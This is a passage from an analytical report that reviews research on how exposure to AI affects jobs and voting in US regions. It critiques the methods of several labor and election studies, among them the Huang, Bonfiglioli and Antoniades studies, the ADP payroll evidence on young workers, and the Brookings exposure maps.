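The most direct remedy is to control for schooling and city size, measured before AI came into wide use so that AI cannot have influenced them. The model should let their effects vary by election, since their relation to the vote does. It can also control for characteristics of occupations. Borusyak and colleagues show that the right regional control is Σ_k s_ik × q_k, where q_k is the characteristic, such as the proportion of people in occupation k who have a degree. Researchers could control for pay, or for whether people can do the job from home, in the same way.

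The rule about incomplete shares also applies here. If some occupations, such as cooking, could never have scored above zero, a region's exposure partly measures the share of its workers in other occupations, and the study needs to control for that share.

Each control removes some of the variation that researchers need. If schooling and city size accounted for 80% of the variance in AI exposure between counties, leaving 20%, the standard error would grow by a factor of 1/√0.2, or about 2.2, other things being equal, and an effect would have to be more than twice as large to be detectable.

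The invented example below shows what variation in exposure remains after such controls. Occupations A and B employ equally educated people, but A has an AI score of 0.8 and B has 0.4. All other occupations score zero. The fourth column gives the exposure each place would have if A and B both scored 0.6, their average.

| | Share in A | Share in B | Exposure | Exposure with average scores | Difference |
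|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| City 2 | 5% | 10% | 0.080 | 0.090 | −0.010 |
| Small town | 2% | 2% | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0 |

On an ordinary map, both cities are more than three times as exposed as the town. The last column removes the influence of schooling, and there the cities differ only slightly, with the town between them. This is a fairer test of AI's effect, but the differences are so small that ordinary local events could easily hide it. The same problem arises with real occupations. Paralegals and court reporters both do legal support work, and paralegals score far higher in the calibrated 2026 ratings, but hardly any county has enough of either for the gap to affect an election. The result can be a study with controls that are right in principle but an instrument that no longer predicts anything, as in Park's reanalysis.

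Researchers can also test the exposure map on elections that AI could not have influenced. They can calculate each county's exposure from its jobs in about 2010 and check whether it predicts the change in votes from 2012 to 2016 or from 2016 to 2020. If it does, exposure is correlated with some cause of voting changes that predates AI. The test needs no new data, and a study of AI and votes that omits it deserves little confidence.

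Passing a test on earlier elections is weaker evidence than failing it. If the estimated effect of AI is 0.8 points and the test has a margin of error of one point, the test could miss an old trend as large as the effect. Subtracting a county's earlier trend from its later vote is also risky, because trends can reverse. Many large cities had been moving toward the Democrats, but in 2024 New York and Los Angeles swung toward the Republicans. A researcher who extended the old trend to 2024 might have attributed the difference to AI.

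When there are few independent shocks, Borusyak and colleagues suggest a method much like the placebo exercise. A researcher shuffles the AI scores at random among comparable occupations, recalculates every county's exposure, re-estimates the effect on votes, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real scores give a larger effect than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method works with a small number of occupations, but only if each shuffled arrangement was as likely to occur as the real one. Accountants and auditors could plausibly have had each other's scores, but swapping them changes almost nothing. A swap that changes much more, such as between accountants and nurses, is hard to defend.

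## Whether AI-exposed regions have lost jobs

Two studies have applied the shift-share method to AI and employment in the 722 mainland commuting zones. Both found that zones more exposed to AI lost jobs relative to less exposed ones. But their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of the evidence since then comes from comparing occupations rather than regions. It shows fewer young people entering exposed jobs but no general loss of employment.

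### Commuting zones before ChatGPT

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, measured exposure by how many firms use AI. In 2021, the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey covered five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Huang averaged the five adoption rates in each industry, treated adoption in 2010 as zero, and weighted each industry by its share of local jobs in 2010. The instrument combined local job shares from 1990 with AI adoption in European Union industries. Huang chose older shares and foreign adoption for the same reasons as the trade studies.

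In zones one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the share of people aged 16 to 65 in work fell by an extra 0.98 percentage points between 2010 and 2021. Average wages fell by an extra 2.3%, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. The employment gap between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure was 1.25 points.

This is a surprisingly large effect for a technology that few firms used. Huang's figures imply that one standard deviation of exposure is only about 1.3 more adopting firms per thousand. If those firms were of average size, they would employ about 0.13% of workers, so even dismissing all of them would directly lower employment by far less than 1%. Adopters may be much larger than average, and averaging across five technologies understates how many firms use at least one. But the exposure measure may also reflect something else that happened to places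 with these industries.

The margin of error is probably also too small, because Huang did not apply Adão and colleagues' correction for zones with similar industries. The confidence interval would include zero if it were 25% wider, and 25% is near the low end of how much that correction widened the intervals in estimates for Chinese imports. Huang also found no significant relationship between AI exposure and employment changes from 1980 to 2010, but this test was too imprecise to rule out an earlier trend nearly as large as the main estimate.

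Comparing regions shows only how they fare relative to each other, so Huang estimated the national effect with a model of trade between regions. In the model, one more AI-adopting firm per thousand changes the national employment rate by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much AI saves employers. If AI does a task for 27% less than a worker would, the national rate rises by 0.14 points, even though exposed zones fall behind the others. It rises because higher incomes and lower prices increase demand for workers everywhere. If the savings are small, the loss of jobs outweighs this extra demand.

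Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reached a similar local result with a different measure. They counted workers in 19 occupations, including data scientists, software developers and computer support specialists, whose job advertisements often require software for machine learning and data analysis. They measured a zone's AI adoption as the increase in these workers over a decade, divided by total employment in 2000. Their instrument combines the national growth of the 19 occupations in each of 188 industries with local job shares from 1980.

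From 2000 to 2020, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption lowered the share of the population in work by about one percentage point per decade. If half of a zone's population works, this amounts to roughly three fewer jobs for each AI-related job added. Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculate that employment in the average zone would have grown by 0.6 points more without AI adoption. *AI adoption and jobs*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the study, presents the 0.6 points as the loss that AI caused. However, Bonfiglioli and colleagues warn against interpreting the figure as a counterfactual, and they did not estimate a national effect.

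Their estimate is more secure than Huang's in two respects. The confidence interval hardly changes when they allow for zones with similar industries, and later AI adoption is not significantly related to employment changes between 1980 and 2000. The measure is less convincing because most of the 19 occupations are ordinary computing jobs. However, counting only data scientists gave almost the same effect, and controlling for investment in software and computers made little difference.

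The estimate also depends heavily on the instrument, which makes the effect nearly seven times as large as in a simple comparison of zones. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the difference to local booms, in which firms hire both AI specialists and other workers. But places with these industries in 1980 may have lost jobs for some other reason.

### Who lost work

The studies agree about education and disagree about age:

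| Group | Huang, 2010–2021 | Bonfiglioli and colleagues, 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 25 | Large loss | Small loss |
| About 25 to 45 | No clear effect | Largest loss |
| Over about 45 | Loss | No clear effect |
| Without a college degree | Loss, mainly among high school graduates | Loss |
| College graduates | No clear effect | No clear effect overall, but gains in science and technology jobs |
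| Sectors | Manufacturing and low-skill services | Services and manufacturing |

The studies may disagree about age partly because they measure employment differently. Huang divided the number of workers in each age group by the population of that group, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues divided it by the population of all ages. Their figure for people aged 25 to 44 therefore also falls if people of that age move away.

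Huang's most exposed zones include San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston, which also rank high on today's exposure maps because of their programmers, analysts and other graduates. But the job losses there seem to have fallen mainly on people without degrees who worked in factories, shops and other low-skill services. Graduate employment did not clearly fall in either study. A forecaster using today's maps could therefore be right about which places will lose jobs but wrong about which residents will be angry.

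Neither study can supply the β for a forecast about generative AI. Huang notes that the study period is too early to cover it, and most firms did not yet use AI in the first of the two decades that Bonfiglioli and colleagues studied. Generative AI also affects different occupations than earlier AI did. A chatbot can answer customers' questions that the software of 2015 could not handle, but it can hardly do the job of a warehouse worker, whom an automated vehicle can replace.

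### Young workers since 2022

The clearest sign of harm since ChatGPT's release is a fall in the number of young workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million employees. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

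More experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample. Young people's employment fell because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs also declined, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Widespread layoffs would have raised that rate. The declines in young people's employment were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, which is some evidence that AI contributed.

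Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. Over the same period, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced this gap to 9.1 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8.0, which is not statistically significant. The education adjustment could be removing a separate cause of the gap, or it could be removing part of AI's own effect, if AI is best at what people learn in college. Some of the gap also predates ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

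*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; updated November 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare occupations with similar workforces, including similar levels of schooling. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in its AI exposure. The decline was only 3% to 5% over three-year periods ending in 2025. Total employment in these occupations did not clearly change, and college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in them.

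Most of the decline came from office and customer service jobs, while programmers and other technical workers contributed little. The decline was concentrated among young people without a college degree. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in the affected occupations, which again suggests slower hiring rather than layoffs. Dominski and colleagues found no similar pattern between 2017 and 2022, so a long-standing trend is less likely to explain this decline than it is to explain the payroll results.

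Remote work may also have raised unemployment among young college graduates. FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates* describes research estimating that it could account for 64% of the increase. The New York Fed put these graduates' unemployment rate at 5.6% in March 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers, according to the University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?* (2026).

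Dominski and colleagues tested whether remote work explained the decline they had found. Adjusting for changes in remote work within each occupation made almost no difference, but also adjusting for the overall level of remote work removed up to half of the decline. The findings on young graduates' unemployment and on the number of young clerks without degrees may both be right, because the two outcomes can have different causes.

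### How much job loss the data could hide

Most studies of exposed occupations as a whole have found no clear loss of employment. But even a strong effect on the jobs concerned could be hard to detect, because people still use AI for only a small part of their work. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed adults spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, considered an extreme case in which employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI, so an occupation whose workers spend 10% of their time using it would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. Meng and Chen then re-estimated an employment comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, which had found no clear effect, and could not rule out a loss of up to 3.9% for such an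 occupation.

The Budget Lab's finding is therefore compatible both with no displacement and with employers turning every hour saved into job cuts. The calculation relies on strong assumptions, including that AI use affects employment the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen also warn against attributing the decline among young workers to AI too readily, because similar relative declines occurred during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

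Layoff announcements are easier to count but harder to interpret, because employers may cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway if it sounds better to investors than falling sales. Cameron (2026) reported in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts announced through October 2026, about 20% of the total recorded by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. These cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand US jobs. Only 1,265 came in October, compared with an average of more than 13,000 a month earlier in the year.

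These numbers could change quickly in a recession. Cameron cites economists at Goldman Sachs who expected employers to do little hiring or firing through 2027 and AI to displace more workers after that. They noted that employment in routine occupations fell sharply in past recessions and did not recover. If AI displaces workers in the same way, layoffs could rise suddenly after several years of little change.

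### Little sign of a regional pattern

The studies by Brynjolfsson, Dominski, Meng and their co-authors all compare occupations, so they cannot show whether exposed places have done worse. Yin, Vu and Persico compared counties, but their estimates changed sign depending on which AI model rated the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and co-authors that exposed college-educated workers in California had higher layoff rates, but a finding from one state cannot establish a pattern across regions.

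General unemployment figures do not show obvious job losses in AI-exposed regions either. Over the year to June 2026, unemployment rates fell in 27 large metropolitan areas and rose in 26, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rates down in 27 large metro areas, up in 26* (2026). Raleigh, which has a large technology industry, tied for the lowest rate at 3.1%. Fresno, in a farming region of California, had the highest at 7.7%. Many local conditions besides AI affect these rates, but a severe AI shock to technology centers would probably have produced a different ranking.

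The American Communities Project (2026), which sorts US counties into 15 types, found that unemployment had risen almost everywhere by January 2026. It had fallen slightly in three types that voted heavily for Trump, including "Rural Middle America". But the labor force grew in only six types, including big cities and college towns, so some of the fall in unemployment elsewhere may reflect people who had stopped looking for work. The difference therefore may not mean that AI was hurting cities more.

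### Why the losses may be spread out

When a factory closes, hundreds of people in one town lose their jobs at about the same time, and their neighbors know why. The effects of slower hiring are spread over time and across regions. A graduate who can't find a job in Seattle may stay with her parents in Ohio and vote there, and she may never know that AI was the reason she wasn't hired.

The payroll figures suggest that regional differences in job losses could be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among these exposed young workers is therefore at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or about 1.1% of all jobs, over three and a half years. In a region where such workers were 20% more common than average, the loss would be 1.3%, only 0.2 points more. By contrast, if a factory with 1,000 employees closes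 in a zone with 20,000 workers, the zone loses 5% of its jobs at once.

Office work is also spread more evenly across regions than manufacturing, as Manning and Aguirre's figures showed for vulnerable clerical workers. Within a town, clerks work for many employers, who will adopt AI at different times. Remote work spreads losses further. If a company in San Francisco replaces 1,000 customer service agents who work from home, the agents may live in dozens of states, and none of their towns will be left with an empty building.

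These are reasons to expect weaker regional effects, but they do not rule out such effects. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that AI adoption in services accounted for most of the local job losses they measured. If that result is sound, office technology can reduce employment in particular regions without any factories closing.

### Towns that depend on clerical work

A large call center is more like a factory than a dentist's front desk because it serves customers elsewhere, employs many people who do similar work, and can close all at once. If one with 1,000 local employees closed in the zone of 20,000 workers, the loss would again be 5%. Because customer service contributed so much to the decline that Dominski and colleagues found, towns with large call centers are among the most likely places for a concentrated loss.

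Muro and his co-authors warn that job losses could hurt state capitals and college towns, which have many clerks, more than large cities, as reported in Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026). *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that 86% of highly exposed workers with little capacity to adapt are women. The workers who start a backlash in these towns could therefore be mostly women, unlike the factory workers of the Rust Belt.

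But state governments and universities rarely shut down. They can reduce their clerical staff by not replacing people who retire, which would make the loss as gradual as it has been elsewhere. Private call centers are a stronger example of employers that could cut many local jobs at once. An occupational average can miss them because it treats 1,000 agents in one building the same as 1,000 spread among 200 small firms. To find the towns at risk of a sudden loss, forecasters would need to know where the large employers are and which of them plan to automate.

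## Studies linking AI exposure to votes

The most direct evidence that AI has already changed American votes comes from *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025), which compares US counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Where demand for AI skills grew faster, the Democratic vote share rose relative to other counties. This would reverse the pattern of 2016, when robot adoption seems to have helped Republicans. On this account, voters were rewarding politicians for a good local job market, so the shift would not be a backlash against AI.

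### Job advertisements and the 2024 vote

Antoniades and colleagues used millions of job advertisements from Lightcast, a company that collects them from job boards, newspapers and employers' websites, and counted those that asked for AI skills. For each occupation in each county, they calculated how much the AI share of advertisements had grown between 2019 and 2023. They then averaged these changes, weighting each occupation by its share of the county's full-time workers in about 2009. In simplified notation, the score for county c is:

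AI growth_c = Σ_j s_cj × (a_cj,2023 − a_cj,2019)

Here s_cj is occupation j's share of the county's workers, and a_cj is the share of the county's advertisements for that occupation that list AI skills. If 4% of a county's workers were programmers in 2009, and the AI share of local advertisements for programmers rose from 5% to 7.5%, programmers would add 0.04 × 0.025, or 0.001, to the county's score. That is about one standard deviation, so counties typically differ by one AI advertisement per thousand.

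The researchers related these scores to the change in the Democratic vote share in 2,715 counties. They compared counties only with others in the same congressional district, and adjusted for demographics, local industries, union membership, Covid-19, robots and Chinese imports. An increase of one standard deviation in AI growth raised the Democratic share by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2.2 to 4.6). The effect was about 5 points in counties where Republicans had won more than 70% of the vote, and about 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

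This is a large response to a small change. By comparison, the difference between high and low exposure to Chinese imports moved the presidential vote by about one point over 16 years. In a hypothetical county with 10,000 job advertisements and 50,000 voters, the estimate implies that ten more advertisements for AI skills are associated with 1,700 more Democratic votes. Ten new workers cannot account for that, so nearly all of the effect would have to come from their neighbors or from wider changes in the local economy.

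### Economic voting and educated newcomers

Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. One is economic voting, in which AI investment increases demand for workers, incomes rise, and voters reward the president's party. The researchers expected moderates to respond most, because committed partisans rarely change their vote over the economy. Data from a large national election survey fit this explanation. Moderates and independents in places with more AI growth were more likely to approve of President Joe Biden, less likely to be unemployed, and more positive about the economy. But a local boom with any other cause would produce the same survey answers.

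The other explanation is that AI jobs attract educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic, so a county's vote changes even if no one changes their mind. The share of residents with a university education did rise with AI growth in Democratic areas, but not in Republican strongholds.

The evidence on individual movers is weaker. Antoniades and colleagues followed about 6,000 people between 2020 and 2024. Among those who moved to another congressional district, people whose destination had one standard deviation more AI growth were ten points more likely to have a higher education, but about equally likely to be Democrats. The researchers use other studies of how educated people vote to infer that the newcomers helped Democrats, but their own data on movers do not show this.

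The number of newcomers also looks too small to explain the effect. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of people with a college degree grew by 1.8 points in the fifth of counties with the most AI growth and by about 1.2 points in the fifth with the least. AI growth in the two groups differed by 2.2 standard deviations, which implies a 7.5-point difference in the Democratic share under the main estimate. Even if every additional graduate had voted Democratic and replaced a Republican voter, that would explain only about a tenth of this difference.

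### A shock that varies by county

The studies of imports and robots measured the shock to each industry nationally, so no single county has much influence on it. Antoniades and colleagues instead used the growth of AI advertisements in the county itself. This undermines the main advantage of a shift-share measure, which is that it separates a region's exposure from whatever else is happening there.

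Suppose 5% of workers in each of two counties were programmers in 2009. A successful software company expands in one county, and the AI share of advertisements for programmers rises there by four percentage points but does not change in the other. The first county scores 0.002, or two standard deviations, and the second scores zero. A measure based on national changes in advertisements would have given both counties the same score, because their job mix was the same. The difference comes entirely from the company's success, which may also have raised wages, house prices and approval of Biden for reasons unrelated to AI.

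Antoniades and colleagues say they rely on share exogeneity, and they defend the design by arguing that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was a surprise. But the surprise concerns the shock, not the local job shares. The release also happened everywhere at once, so it cannot explain why employers in one county wanted more AI skills than those in another. A better test would replace local growth in AI job advertisements with growth for the same occupation in the rest of the country, and check whether the effect remained.

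When counties are compared only within congressional districts, a large urban county that fills a district on its own has no comparison and adds nothing to the estimate. Most of the evidence must therefore come from districts with many counties, which are mainly rural, and not from places like San Francisco. Rural counties also have few job advertisements. If an occupation employs 0.3% of a county's workers and has three local advertisements, a single one that mentions AI can move the county's measured exposure by a standard deviation. Random errors of this kind normally make an estimate smaller, so the size of this one is harder to explain.

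The score is also narrower than AI adoption. Its list of skills includes machine learning and computer vision, but also Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and Splunk, which searches computer logs. No skill on the list refers to ChatGPT, generative AI or large language models, even though the study attributes the shock to ChatGPT.

Antoniades and colleagues interpret the score as labor market tightness, meaning the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. But the number of job seekers cancels out of their formula, which leaves only the AI share of advertisements. If a county's employers cut their advertisements for an occupation from 1,000 to 500, and ten mention AI both before and after the cut, the AI share doubles from 1% to 2%. The county then appears to be booming even though hiring has halved. Layoffs caused by AI do not enter the score, so the study cannot show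 how displaced workers vote.

### How well the result holds up

Antoniades and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they left out each congressional district in turn, and it was similar with or without computing jobs. They also adjusted for Google searches about AI, in case voters were responding to news about the technology rather than to the job market. Finally, they calculated that an unmeasured cause could overturn the result only if it mattered more than import competition, the strongest of the other shocks they considered. But a local boom after the pandemic could easily have mattered more to voters in 2024 than imports that had arrived two decades earlier.

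The most useful check repeats the analysis for 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT. The estimated effect on the Democratic share was only 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ends at about one point, so an earlier trend of this kind could explain less than a third of the later effect. But in the same test, AI growth made a county an estimated 2.7 points more likely to flip to the Democrats. That result is significant at the 5% level, and it should not have appeared if AI had no effect yet. Donald Trump was also president during those years. If AI hiring was already helping his party and also attracting educated Democrats, the two effects could have canceled out, leaving an estimate near zero.

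A more basic doubt is that the study's summary of its data conflicts with how US counties actually vote. According to the summary, the Democratic share rose by 5 points in the average county between 2020 and 2024, and by 71 points in the county with the largest gain. But Kamala Harris won a smaller share of the national vote than Biden had, and did worse than him in most counties. The summary also classes 90% of counties as close races, although most US counties vote heavily for one party.

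The results for flipped counties are just as puzzling. Antoniades and colleagues estimate that AI growth made Democrats 6.4 points more likely to flip a county, but few if any counties switched from Trump in 2020 to Harris in 2024. Elsewhere they describe the flips as going from Democratic to Republican. Some of this may be mislabeling, but the 3.4-point estimate deserves little weight until someone recalculates it from official returns.

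### The left or the party in office

Even if the estimate is right, it could mean either that AI helps the left or that it helps whoever is in office while it creates jobs, because in 2024 the Democrats were both the left-wing party and the president's party. Antoniades and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the incumbent was "coincidentally left-wing" and that only the arrival of educated workers should favor the left regardless of who governs.

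The table shows how each process would affect the vote in counties where that process is stronger, compared with other counties. The first and last rows assume economic voting.

| | Democratic president | Republican president |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates local jobs | Democrats gain | Republicans gain |
| AI jobs attract educated workers | Democrats gain | Democrats gain |
| AI displaces local workers | Democrats lose | Democrats gain |

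The 2024 result comes entirely from the left-hand column, where the first two rows look the same, but the study contains some indirect evidence for telling them apart. The effect was largest in Republican strongholds, where the share of educated residents did not rise with AI growth, so economic voting would have to explain most of it. In that case, most of the Democratic gain should become a Republican gain under a Republican president. This would fit Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth's finding that voters in counties with many workers in high-skilled industries rewarded the president's party.

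Midterm elections under a Republican president, such as those of November 2026, are an imperfect test. A Democratic gain in AI-exposed counties could mean that educated workers had moved in or that AI had displaced workers who already lived there, and these explanations have very different implications for regulation. Antoniades and colleagues also limited their argument to presidential elections, because they expected fewer moderates to vote in other races. Forecasters who want to predict laws need to know about those other races, which decide who sits in Congress and the state legislatures.

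### Mixed results from Europe

European studies also disagree about which parties gain. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which used surveys and experiments in western Europe, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The proposed explanation is that exposed workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid, so they have less reason to want redistribution.

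*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found, by contrast, that people in more exposed occupations across 26 European countries were more likely to support the radical right. The study measured exposure by comparing patents with the tasks in each occupation, and its survey data predate ChatGPT. It may therefore have captured the effects of older kinds of automation, which had already been linked to support for the radical right.

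Both studies compare people in different occupations, so neither shows that exposed regions changed their votes. But they suggest that the American result would not apply everywhere. If AI mostly benefits educated professionals, the party that gains may be the one they tend to support, which is the Democratic Party in the United States but often a center-right party in Europe.

Expectations may matter more than current pay for people who have not yet started work. Inglese (2025) argues in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* that students who expect AI to devalue their degrees will feel cheated and turn from mainstream parties to protest parties. Antoniades and colleagues cite Inglese's research as a sign that young people may, if anything, move left. Such a shift could be an early form of backlash that would appear in university towns before any graduates had lost jobs.

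### Two Brookings maps with opposite forecasts

Most public forecasts rely on maps of exposure, not estimates of its effect. On the county map by Muro and colleagues, 62 of the 100 most exposed counties are Democratic, and they hold three quarters of the group's population. They include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties that contain Seattle and Minneapolis. Exposure differs much less between states than the voting pattern might suggest. It is 13% to 17% in places such as Massachusetts, New York and California, and 10% to 11% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia are in the 15 most exposed states, while Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are in the middle.

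Muro and colleagues say that the map does not imply immediate job losses in Democratic places, or that anxiety about AI is making more people vote Democratic. Their prediction of agitated voters therefore depends on the assumption that workers in more exposed places are more afraid, which the map cannot test.

Brookings had made the same kind of argument after the 2018 midterms but reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* measured the share of each occupation's tasks that existing technology could automate. Nine of the ten most exposed states had voted for Trump in 2016, and Democrats represented 4 of the 50 most exposed congressional districts and all 50 of the least exposed.

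| | Map after the 2018 midterms | Map of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of exposure | Tasks that existing technology could automate | Use of Claude, with double weight on automation |
| Most exposed work | Factories, transportation, routine services | Programming, marketing and other office work |
| Examples of high exposure | Indiana, Kentucky, small towns | Manhattan, San Francisco, Silicon Valley |
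| Examples of low exposure | New York City, Silicon Valley, central Boston | Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming |
| Party of the most exposed places | Mostly Republican | Mostly Democratic |

A district covering much of Silicon Valley was among the ten least exposed on the earlier map. On the later map, Santa Clara County, in the heart of Silicon Valley, is among the places where AI might cause special anxiety. The maps differ because the researchers measured a different technology, not because residents changed occupations, so each map may reasonably describe the risk from the technology it covers.

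Lists of the most exposed places also exaggerate the political divide. On the earlier map, the average Republican district had 47.5% of its tasks at risk and the average Democratic district had 44.7%. The averages differed by less than three points, yet nearly all of the 50 most exposed districts were Republican. Brookings noted that many vulnerable production, service and clerical workers lived in Democratic areas, and suggested that the two parties might cooperate to help them.

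### The Wired Belt and the swing states

Chakravorti's forecast is more specific than either map. In *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'* (Financial Times, 2026), he wrote that seven swing states have one-sixth of the country's vulnerable jobs, which pay $119.5 billion a year. He named Bucks County in Pennsylvania, Gwinnett County in Georgia and Maricopa County in Arizona as places where a few thousand votes could sway a national election. He thinks threatened workers there could turn out in large numbers in 2026 and be decisive by 2028. He expects them to be effective because writers, programmers and marketing analysts know how to publish their grievances and use their professional networks.

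The seven swing states have one-sixth of the vulnerable jobs and about 18% of the US population, so their jobs are slightly less vulnerable than the national average. These states matter because their elections are close, and any large group of workers there would matter for the same reason, including nurses and truck drivers.

The evidence for the suburbs is weaker still. Digital Planet's index uses employment data for whole metropolitan areas, so it has no separate figure for Bucks County, which is part of the Philadelphia area. It cannot show whether the suburbs are more at risk than the city.

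The dates also have little support. According to its published methodology, Digital Planet assumed that AI already does 25% of the work in the most automated tasks. It then moved every task forward by 5 units along an S-shaped curve of adoption. A task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, and one that is 10% automated becomes 94% automated. According to the methodology, these units have no fixed relation to years, so neither the projection of job losses within two to five years nor the prediction of a revolt by 2026 or 2028 comes from the model.

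The choice of 5 units may also affect which places look most vulnerable. If Digital Planet had moved the same two tasks forward by only 2 units, they would have reached 7% and 45%, putting the more automated task more than six times as far along as the other, instead of about one and a half times. Regions that depend on different jobs could therefore rank differently.

Chakravorti does not predict which party will benefit. He told Angelo that these voters lean Democratic but moved right in 2024, and that either party could win them with a convincing plan for the transition to an AI economy. This is sensible given the uncertainty, but it makes the forecast hard to disprove, since a swing toward either party would fit it. His prediction of high turnout is easier to test. It conflicts with the evidence that robots reduced turnout, although educated office workers generally vote more than factory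 workers and may react differently.

### Why Democrats use AI more at work

Bloom and Makridis analyzed 34,749 survey responses from American workers in 2024 and 2025. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI at least a few times a week. Adjusting for education alone reduced the gap to 0.8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. Maps that link AI to Democratic counties may therefore reflect differences in education rather than a distinctive attitude to AI among Democrats.

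When the researchers also compared people of similar age and background in the same broad occupation and industry, the gap reversed, and Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often. Democrats' occupations were more exposed to AI, scoring 0.18 standard deviations higher on the 2023 task ratings, but almost all of this difference disappeared after adjustments for education, industry and demographics.

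This does not rule out a political effect of AI. Bloom and Makridis compared people in similar jobs, so they could test whether party affiliation influences the use of AI, but not whether having an exposed job influences votes, which is the effect a regional forecast depends on. Their findings do show that the county maps mostly reflect where educated office workers live. They also show that average exposure was similar in the two parties in late 2025, at 0.459 for Democrats and 0.433 for Republicans on a scale from 0 to 1, so a backlash among exposed workers would involve many people in both parties.

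Fear of losing work did not follow the same pattern as use. In the 2024 and 2025 data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a revised version of the study with data for early 2026, Bloom and Makridis report a gap of 4.2 points between the parties that differences in education and occupation do not explain. Democrats had held the more exposed jobs throughout, so exposure alone is unlikely to explain why the gap appeared when it did. Democrats and Republicans may have started to hear different things about AI from politicians and the news, in which case fear of AI could spread along party lines rather than according to the local mix of jobs.

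## Surveys and experiments on whether workers blame AI

Job losses cause a backlash against AI only if people hold AI responsible. In 2016, Americans at risk from automation were more hostile than others to trade and immigration, and hardly anyone named automation as a national problem. Most people now expect AI to destroy jobs, and many want governments to act. But their views seem to depend more on what they think AI will do to the country than on how exposed their own jobs are. This makes a map of exposed jobs less useful for forecasting where people will demand regulation.

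### Blaming foreigners for automation

Wu (2022), in *Misattributed blame*, used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a national survey. She identified the occupations of 2,652 respondents from how they described their work, and gave each occupation a published estimate of automation risk, from 0 for a job that computers could not do to 1 for a job they could do entirely. She compared views on trade, immigration and offshoring among workers with different levels of risk, adjusting for education, income, party, nationalism and import competition in their industry.

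Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, but the effects were modest. If 50% of workers in one occupation wanted less immigration, Wu's estimates imply that about 56% would in an otherwise similar occupation whose risk was higher by half the scale. The same comparison gives about 54% for opposition to trade agreements. She found no clear relationship between risk and views on offshoring, which 70% of respondents wanted the government to discourage.

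Some of these workers may have had good reason to fear foreign competition. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for people in jobs that face little of it, and found associations about as strong. She concludes that workers blame foreigners for what technology is doing to them. This could help explain why Europeans vulnerable to robots turned to radical-right parties, which campaign mainly against immigration. But Wu inferred the blame from views on trade and immigration, because she had no data on what respondents thought threatened their jobs. Answers to an open question about the country's most important problem are more direct evidence that they overlooked technology, since only three of 3,650 mentioned automation or technology.

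Wu also found that workers in occupations that were already highly automated were less opposed to trade than other workers. But among people without work, those who had held highly automated jobs, and may have lost them, were more hostile to both trade and immigration. A survey of today's office workers could likewise find little resentment of AI because the people AI displaced no longer work in offices.

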